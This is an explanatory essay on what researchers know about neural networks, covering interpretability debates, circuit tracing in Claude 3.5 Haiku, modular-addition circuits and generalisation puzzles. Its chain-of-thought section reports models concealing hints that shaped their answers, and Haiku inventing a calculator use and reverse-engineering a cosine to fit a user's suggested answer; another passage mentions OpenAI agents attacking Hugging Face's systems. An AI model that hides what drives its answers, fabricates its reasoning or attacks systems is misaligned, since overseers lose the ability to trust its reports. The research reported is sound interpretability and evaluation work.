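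Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that useful inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that demanding theory first had done harm before. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, he said, partly because nobody could prove that training them would work, despite plenty of evidence that it did.

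Both men accepted that practice had moved ahead of theory, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. LeCun's view of how progress happens has held up well. Deep learning improved enormously after 2017 without a complete theory, and the Olmo 3 team still chose some of its learning rates by trying several. But his examples fit training methods better than they fit trained networks. The people who built steam engines lacked a general theory of heat and work, but they knew what every valve and piston was for. Engineers who train networks lack much of the general theory and also have to discover what the parts do.

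### The claim that the problem had been solved

According to If Anyone Builds It, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in 2023 that AI was no longer a black box, first in a briefing to the US president and later in a submission to the UK Parliament. The statement said that supporters of AI safety guidelines often mention the black box, "where the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent", but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not specify the advancements. LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the statement. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum.

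Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that tries to reverse-engineer networks, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and he did not think it was a reasonable misinterpretation. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the text he had signed and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. *If Anyone Builds It* opposes the firm's position on regulation, but its account quotes the statement and two of the replies directly. It adds that neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have asked either government to correct the record.

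The firm also said that the supposed solution ensured the integrity of "open-source code models". Publishing a model gives people access to it, but the firm had defined the black box in terms of the logic behind a model's conclusions. On a generous reading, the firm could have meant only that anyone can inspect a published model. LeCun's signature is surprising after his reply to Rahimi, although he did not strictly contradict himself. In 2017 he was discussing the theory of training methods, which could be missing even if researchers were able to explain individual answers.

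### What executives have conceded

The heads of the leading AI companies have contradicted what Andreessen Horowitz told the two governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a 2024 summit in Geneva that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said the same year that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that people are right to be concerned when they learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *If Anyone Builds It* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who conceded the point in 2025, but does not quote him.

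This lack of understanding has precedents in medicine, although Amodei called it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His description is true of machines that people design part by part, but doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. Drug companies have also long employed scientists to find out how their drugs work, which counts against the claim in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that leading companies have never before created entire divisions to understand their own products.

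On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, VandeHei and Allen quoted several people on the theme that nobody fully understands AI. Those people were talking about different things, as were many of the speakers in the earlier debates.

| Speaker | What the speaker said | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hill, 2023 | "We know exactly how deep learning works" | Has access and the recipe |
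| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | People designed the learning algorithm but don't know exactly how the resulting networks do things | Has the recipe, lacks the mechanism |
| Sundar Pichai, 2023 | Engineers can't quite tell why a model gave a particular answer | Lacks the mechanism |
| Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, 2026 | Engineers are much less able to design specific behaviours than in traditional software | Lacks control |
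| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Checking whether models have the intended goals "is starting to get really hard" | Lacks reliable prediction |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | "No one fully understands the consequences" of very capable AI | None of the six; he means effects on the world |

Altman's remark is the easiest to misread. It could remain true even if researchers found the mechanism behind every output of GPT-6 Astra, just as historians could know everything about how a printing press works and still be surprised by what printing does to a society.

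Hill's sentence comes from her reply to Welsh in Communications of the ACM, in which she called the search for meaningful parts inside a network misguided. Google DeepMind thinks the search is worthwhile and in December 2025 released a large set of free tools for examining its Gemma models. The company compares the tools to a microscope and hopes to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state", which in the 9.11 example would be a difference between the model's stated reason and the mechanism that produced its answer.

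Investigators can have too much to read even when the material is in plain English. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning and messages. There was so much that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", according to their report, which VandeHei and Allen quote. Burrell's point about scale applies to the text a system produces as well as to its weights.

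### What researchers expect

Executives and well-known critics may not be typical of the field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. In the autumn of 2023, they asked 912 of them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know "the true reasons" for a system's choices. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way that humans can understand. Only 20 per cent gave it a better than even chance, and the median answer was "unlikely", which stood for a probability of 10 to 40 per cent.

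The survey question requires the system itself to explain its output, so it would not be enough for researchers to find the mechanism. Transluce's researchers found a likely cause of the 9.11 mistake while the model was still giving other reasons for its answer. A respondent could therefore have expected great progress on mechanisms and still have answered "unlikely". The question also concerns users, who have less access and usually less training than engineers. It does not directly measure how well researchers think they understand the systems.

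Grace and colleagues asked smaller groups related questions about the year 2043. The median respondent saw an even chance that at least some of the most advanced systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. This is somewhat more hopeful, but part of the difference may come from the wording, since "at least some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones. About 69 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise people.

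The respondents study AI but do not have a record of accurate forecasts, and only 15 per cent of those invited took part. Small changes to a question also produced very different answers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are very similar. The 20 per cent figure shows that most respondents doubted that users would get true explanations by 2028, but it is not a measured probability.

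AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, published a new round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports its main findings on the timing of advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe, but these do not show whether the survey repeated the question about true reasons. Any answers to that question would date from December 2024, when the researchers took part, and so would not reflect later models or interpretability work. The response rate fell to 10 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies have the fullest access to the most capable models, but according to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it probably under-represents them because they now publish less at the venues from which it drew its names.

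## What is known about how networks compute their outputs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. They have described a few tiny networks almost completely. For commercial language models, they have worked out parts of the computation on some prompts.

### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest success involves modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as they do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that the number after 112 is 0. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. They were studying grokking, in which a network learns to handle new examples long after it has memorised the training ones, but they also worked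 out how the finished network adds.

The method is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees. The number 7 becomes an angle of 210 degrees, and 8 becomes 240 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees. The hour at 90 degrees is 3, which is the time seven hours after 8 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. On a clock face, these are the hour's height above the centre and its distance to the right. Trigonometry gives the coordinates of the combined angle:

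cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The coordinates of 7 are −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 8 are −0.5 and −0.87. The formulas turn these into 0 and 1, the coordinates of 3, which is level with the clock's centre and at its far right.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined angle. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. The network reduces this risk by using five circles, each with a different distance between neighbouring numbers. Suppose a second clock had 150 degrees between one hour and the next. An answer wrong by one hour would score −0.87 there, which would bring its total for both clocks to 0. The correct answer would total 2, and no other answer would total more than 1.

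Nobody had put circles or trigonometry into the architecture or the training examples. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, then tested whether the waves explained its answers. Single-frequency formulas accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 units in the network's main processing layer. When the team replaced those units with the formulas, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

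The team also removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 per cent. If the explanation had missed an important part of the method, removing everything else should have increased the loss.

This is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get, but the conditions were favourable because the network had one layer and one task, and mathematicians already knew what a good solution might look like. Nanda and colleagues still had to do a lot of manual work. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, a different architecture that processes its inputs one after another.

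### The same task with a different method

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use another method. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they find the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding the angles. On a clock, the halfway points for all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one straight line through the centre.

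| Numbers that add up to 3 | Their angles | Direction of the halfway point | Its distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30° and 60° | 45° | 0.97 |
| 12 and 3 | 0° and 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 7 and 8 | 210° and 240° | 225° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 10 | 150° and 300° | 225° | 0.26 |

Each possible answer has its own line, and the network in effect picks the line nearest the halfway point. The areas around the lines look like pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza and the rotation method the Clock.

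The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the halfway point is the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by combining several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

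This weakness helped the team tell the methods apart. A Pizza network should favour the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network should favour it equally at any distance. In the network with one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

The Clock method requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention makes possible. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with units that replace negative numbers with zero. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network's attention could respond to the input, and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more important. Engineers who changed this setting for another reason could change the network's method without noticing, because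 both methods can reach perfect accuracy.

Most of the networks fitted neither description neatly. Among networks that answered every test question correctly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers on lines or complicated curves, which the team left for future study. The criterion for a clean circle was strict, so some of the networks that missed it may have come close. The team could not say how most of its networks did modular addition, even though it is one of the easiest tasks to study.

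*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different networks share a single abstract algorithm. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues. Clock and Pizza networks both turn numbers into angles and combine several circles, but they differ in how they compute an answer from two points. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

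### How researchers trace a language model

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think one cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. Two units can represent three concepts, for example, if the concepts correspond to the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one concept is present, the pair of numbers identifies it, but a value of −0.5 in the first unit could, on its own, indicate either the second or the third concept.

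Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that stand for something identifiable. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few remaining entries. Its loss has two parts:

loss = error in the rebuilt activations + λ × penalty for active entries

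Researchers choose λ, and a higher value leaves fewer entries active but usually makes the copy less accurate. They hope that each entry will correspond to one concept, because most passages of text involve only a few of the many concepts a model can represent. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to read the text that activates each entry and judge whether it has a common theme.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the activity at the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool, the transcoder, which learns to imitate part of a network and replaces the blocks of units between a transformer's attention layers with features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

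To trace one answer, the software runs the prompt through a copy of the model in which features have replaced the blocks of units. It adds a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, and it uses the same attention pattern as the original model. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to that later feature's input.

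The software works back from the answer and keeps the features and connections that contributed most to it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the items in the diagram and reduces the behaviour the diagram explains by about a fifth. Hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so researchers group related features by hand. The result is a circuit, a set of connected features that carries out an identifiable part of the computation.

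The circuit describes the copy, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original blocks of a smaller 18-layer model with the features, without corrections, and this copy chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure might differ on ordinary text. With the corrections, the copy always gives the original's output for the traced prompt, but that does not prove that it uses the same steps.

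Researchers therefore test a circuit by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". In the traced circuit, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku completed the sentence with "Sacramento". The circuit also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku did not rely entirely on the two-step route.

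The same method produced evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can prepare several words ahead. In a rhyming poem, features for the word "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the line that ended with it. When the team activated features for a different final word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because Haiku did not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

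### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by at least two routes at once. One route adds approximate values, a number near 36 and a number near 60, to get a total near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total ending in 5, and together the two results favour 95.

The last-digit route depends on features that work like entries in an addition table, each responding to a particular pair of digits. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs such features. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If a feature is to detect digits that add up to 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But these two sums contain the same four digits as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both pass the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must also pass it, although they add up to 4 and 6. A feature therefore cannot detect a total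 of 5 directly from the separate digits, and features for particular pairs have to come first.

The team tested the circuit by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The circuit correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but it did not reliably predict the new digit.

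Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6 + 9 feature was also active in text that contained no sums. In an academic reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, it was active just before Haiku predicted the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku had learned a general way to add last digits rather than just memorising the answer to 36 + 59.

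Lindsey and colleagues write that tracing gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They call this a rough estimate, and they chose which prompts to try. Even where tracing succeeded, they say, the published circuits capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of Haiku's computation that anyone understands is much smaller than a quarter.

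The method also records which information attention moved between positions, but not why. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found many of the same features active in all three languages. The step from "small" to "large" seemed to work by changing which positions the model attended to, so the circuit could not show it.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets outsiders trace computations in models with published weights. The company is fairly modest about what the method has achieved. Its summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, states that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

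### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI tried training a simpler network instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit could therefore receive information from only a few places, which left less room for mixing unrelated concepts.

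The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, the team removed as much of the model as possible while leaving it able to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss. When the team disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse.

In Python, quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one unit becomes active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the text must end.

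Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A high average indicates that one list sits inside another. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets on a very long list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for an explanation than a fit to behaviour the researchers have already seen.

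Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team accepts that nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translated between the two sets of activations. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

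A small circuit can still contain weights that make sense only in combination. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined whether single weights have meanings of their own in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and another ordinary model called Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the ordinary models. Weights with individual explanations are more like those in Deep Blue or Arthur Samuel's checkers program, though people had to find their meanings after training instead of defining them beforehand.

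### Whether there is only one explanation

More than one circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour. For example, the logical function "exclusive or" outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1. Both methods give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so the outputs alone cannot show which method the network uses.

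Looking inside a network does not always settle how it computes its output either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions like this one so that they could list every candidate explanation. Under the field's usual tests, several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also match the activity of the same network.

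Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict and control what a network does may not need a unique explanation. This is reasonable when the explanations agree about the cases that matter. It is less reassuring when they agree on every tested input but differ on others, because an explanation is most useful for inputs that nobody has tried.

Further experiments can rule out some explanations. Numbers arranged in circles are consistent with both the Clock and the Pizza, so Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two by checking how the scores changed with distance. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists would have failed if the model had counted brackets exactly. But a commercial language model has many more possible explanations than a one-layer network, and researchers have tested far fewer of them.

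Two partial explanations of how language models add may overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, found that language models add partly by the Clock method, with the numbers arranged along a helix, a curve like a spring. Last digits repeat every ten numbers, like the hours on a ten-hour clock, so Haiku's last-digit features might be another description of the same kind of rotation. Alternatively, Haiku might use a different method from the models in that study.

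### Whether the tools are useful

An explanation can also be accurate but of little practical use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's original activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

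This was a fair test of one promised benefit, but it favoured the probe because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools such as probes can test an idea once someone has it, but argue that features are more useful for finding mechanisms nobody thought to look for. The "rabbit" features are a good example, since the team had expected Haiku to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. The tools that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models in December 2025 still included sparse autoencoders.

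Researchers now disagree about what the field should aim for. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked out most of the modular-addition circuit, favours a pragmatic approach in which researchers start from a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps, rather than attempting to reverse-engineer whole networks. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more ambitious goal of understanding a network's computation completely.

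The argument for seeking a complete explanation is that it should keep working on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a probe may have learned a pattern that happens to hold in its examples. The weight-sparse models show that researchers can come close to such an explanation for very small tasks. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument about networks that recognise objects or play Go. The pragmatic approach has the advantage of not depending on whether a simple description is possible, but it may leave people with tools whose failures they cannot explain.

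### Whether a model can explain itself

Asking a chatbot how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its features, but its explanation can differ from the traced computation. After Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The traced circuit also combined 6 and 9, but the team found no step that carried a 1, and Haiku's reply did not mention the path that estimated the sum's size.

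Haiku learned to describe addition from text in which people explain how they add. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing in training required the description to match the circuit. The reply correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but not how Haiku computed the sum. In Lipton's terms, the explanation is post-hoc, like those people give for their own decisions.

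Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a model can write down an intermediate result in a chain of thought and use it later. This might make a chain of thought more reliable than an explanation written after the answer. But the answer does not have to depend on the steps, and the steps may leave out something that affected it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours that answer, or information hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers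 checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models were trained to reason in writing before they answered. A separate experiment used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to use the hints on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

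These experiments show that a reader cannot assume a chain of thought mentions everything that influenced the answer. They do not show that 61 to 75 per cent of all chains of thought are misleading, because the rates come from models released in early 2025 and from hints that a model could follow without working anything out. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results, and in that case the text has to contain some of the real work.

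Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought to see whether the written steps matched the model's internal computation. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the circuit computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no access to one, and the team found no sign of a real calculation.

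In the remaining example, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user had said that the final answer was 4. The circuit showed that Haiku divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to fit it, whereas in the square-root example Haiku still reached the right answer.

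A reader would have had trouble telling the invented cosine from a calculated one from the text alone. The team found the difference by tracing, but it had chosen these prompts with a good idea of what it would find. Tracing also could not explain why Haiku had used the suggested answer, because that depended on attention.

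## What is known about why networks generalise

A traced circuit can show how a network reached an answer, but not why training on one set of examples should produce good answers on others. Good performance on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation, and it is puzzling because more than one function always fits the training data. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x both pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and the three points do not determine which is right.

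Asking why networks generalise can mean asking why their average error is low on new inputs that resemble the training data, or which of the many functions that fit the data a particular network has learned. Researchers have made much more progress on the first question. Their results leave the second open, because two networks can make equally few mistakes and still disagree about a particular input.

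### Networks that memorise random labels

Classical statistics attributes low error on new data to limits on a model's flexibility. A straight line cannot pass through a hundred scattered points, so if a line does fit a hundred points closely, the pattern is probably real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the theorems behind this idea. If a class of functions has limited flexibility, and the training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same source, error on the training data is a good guide to error on new data. The guarantee weakens as the class becomes more flexible, and it disappears for a class that can fit any labels.

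Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks are flexible enough to lose the guarantee. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, gave these results:

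| Labels | Precautions against memorising | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping and a penalty on large weights | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, guessing gets 10 per cent right, so the network trained on random labels had learned nothing that applied to new images. It had memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, which took only a little longer than learning the true ones. The networks could also fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

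A calculation in the same paper makes this less surprising. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 weights are enough for 50,000 images, and the network in the table had sixteen times as many.

The networks in the last two rows had the same architecture, number of weights and training procedure, but the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A complete explanation of this difference must therefore include the data. The usual precautions against overfitting explain little of it, since leaving them out lowered test accuracy by only about 3 points.

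Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Their error on new images rose gradually with the share of random labels, so they had evidently learned the real pattern as well as memorising the wrong labels.

The experiment prompted much research, but six years later *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation. Zhang's team had republished its paper in 2021 with the word "still" added to the title. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked Chiyuan Zhang whether deep learning still required rethinking generalisation, and he answered, "Kind of yes and no."

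### The preference for simple functions

A flexible model can generalise if training favours simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well. Wilson (2025) illustrates this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* with a polynomial, which is a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a weight. He adds a penalty to the loss that is larger for higher powers. Suppose the penalty is 10 times the square of the weight on x, plus 100 times the square of the weight on x², plus 1,000 times the square of the weight on x³. The line y = x and the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x both pass through the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but the line has a penalty of 10 and the curve has a penalty of 90 + 900 + 1,000 = 1,990. Training would end up very close to the line.

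Wilson's polynomial has powers up to 150, and the higher powers remain available if needed to fit the data. It fits simple patterns with simple curves and can also pass through every point of pure noise, much as Zhang's networks could learn either true or random labels.

Zhang's networks generalised without any explicit penalty, so their preference for simple functions must have come from somewhere else, possibly from gradient descent. A network that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5, can fit it with many pairs of weights, including 5 and 0, 3 and 1, and 1 and 2. If both weights start at zero, every update changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, because the second input is twice as large. Training therefore ends at 1 and 2, which have the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit, even though no penalty on large weights was included.

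Zhang and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent in linear models generally finds a solution with small weights. They did not think this explained why some architectures generalise better than others. Simon and colleagues described a related tendency in deep linear networks, which have many layers but lack the simple fixed functions that ordinary networks apply between layers. Starting from small weights, these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

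### Double descent

In 2018, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues found that as certain models grew, their error on new data fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. If flexibility were the main danger, error should fall at first and then keep rising once a model is large enough to fit noise. A year later, according to MIT Technology Review, Boaz Barak and others reported that double descent also occurs as researchers add training data or train for longer.

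The peak comes near the point where a model can only just fit its training data. A line y = a + bx, which has two weights, shows why. Suppose the true relationship is y = x, but one training label is 0.1 too high.

| Training examples | Line found by gradient descent from zero | Prediction at x = 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | y = 0.5 + 0.5x | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.2) | y = −1 + 2x | 5 | 2 |
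| (1, 1), (1.1, 1.2) and (2, 2) | y = 0.093 + 0.956x | 2.96 | 0.04 |

Many lines pass through a single point, and gradient descent finds one with small weights. Only one line passes through two points, and fitting a mistake of 0.1 doubles its slope. The second example therefore makes the prediction worse, an effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With three points, no line fits exactly, and the mistake has less influence. Adding weights instead of examples can also bring the error down from its peak. Once a model has more weights than it needs, many functions fit the data again, and training can settle on a simpler one.

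Mistaken labels cause the problem in this example. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that double descent in deep networks is most prominent when researchers add errors to the labels. It is weaker when they stop training early. Researchers have since studied it in newer systems, such as the image generators in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026).

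Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, called double descent an illusion. She and her colleagues argued that the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity, because extra weights sometimes make a model less complex. With a better measure, large models might conform to classical statistics. Wilson takes a similar view. He traces double descent to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. He also measures how many independent combinations of weights the data determine, and finds that this number falls as the total number of weights rises during the second descent. The drop in error is real, but it conflicts with classical statistics only if one assumes that more weights always mean more complexity.

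### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues reported that a network's accuracy on new examples could rise from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training data, an effect called grokking. Smaller training sets required longer training. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI had discovered the effect by accident, when they left some arithmetic experiments running for days instead of hours. The network that adds by rotation is a later example of grokking.

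Grokking suggests that a network's performance on its training data does not show whether it has finished learning. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, asked in 2024 whether anyone could ever be confident that a model had stopped learning.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed an explanation of grokking based on the overall size of the weights. When they plotted loss against this size, the curve for training data was L-shaped, with low loss at moderate or larger weights, while the curve for new data was U-shaped, with low loss only at moderate weights. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training examples quickly but do badly on new ones until some pressure, such as a size penalty, slowly shrinks the weights. Using this idea, the team produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the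 arithmetic-like tasks where it was first seen. This control over the effect is good evidence that the explanation identifies at least part of the cause.

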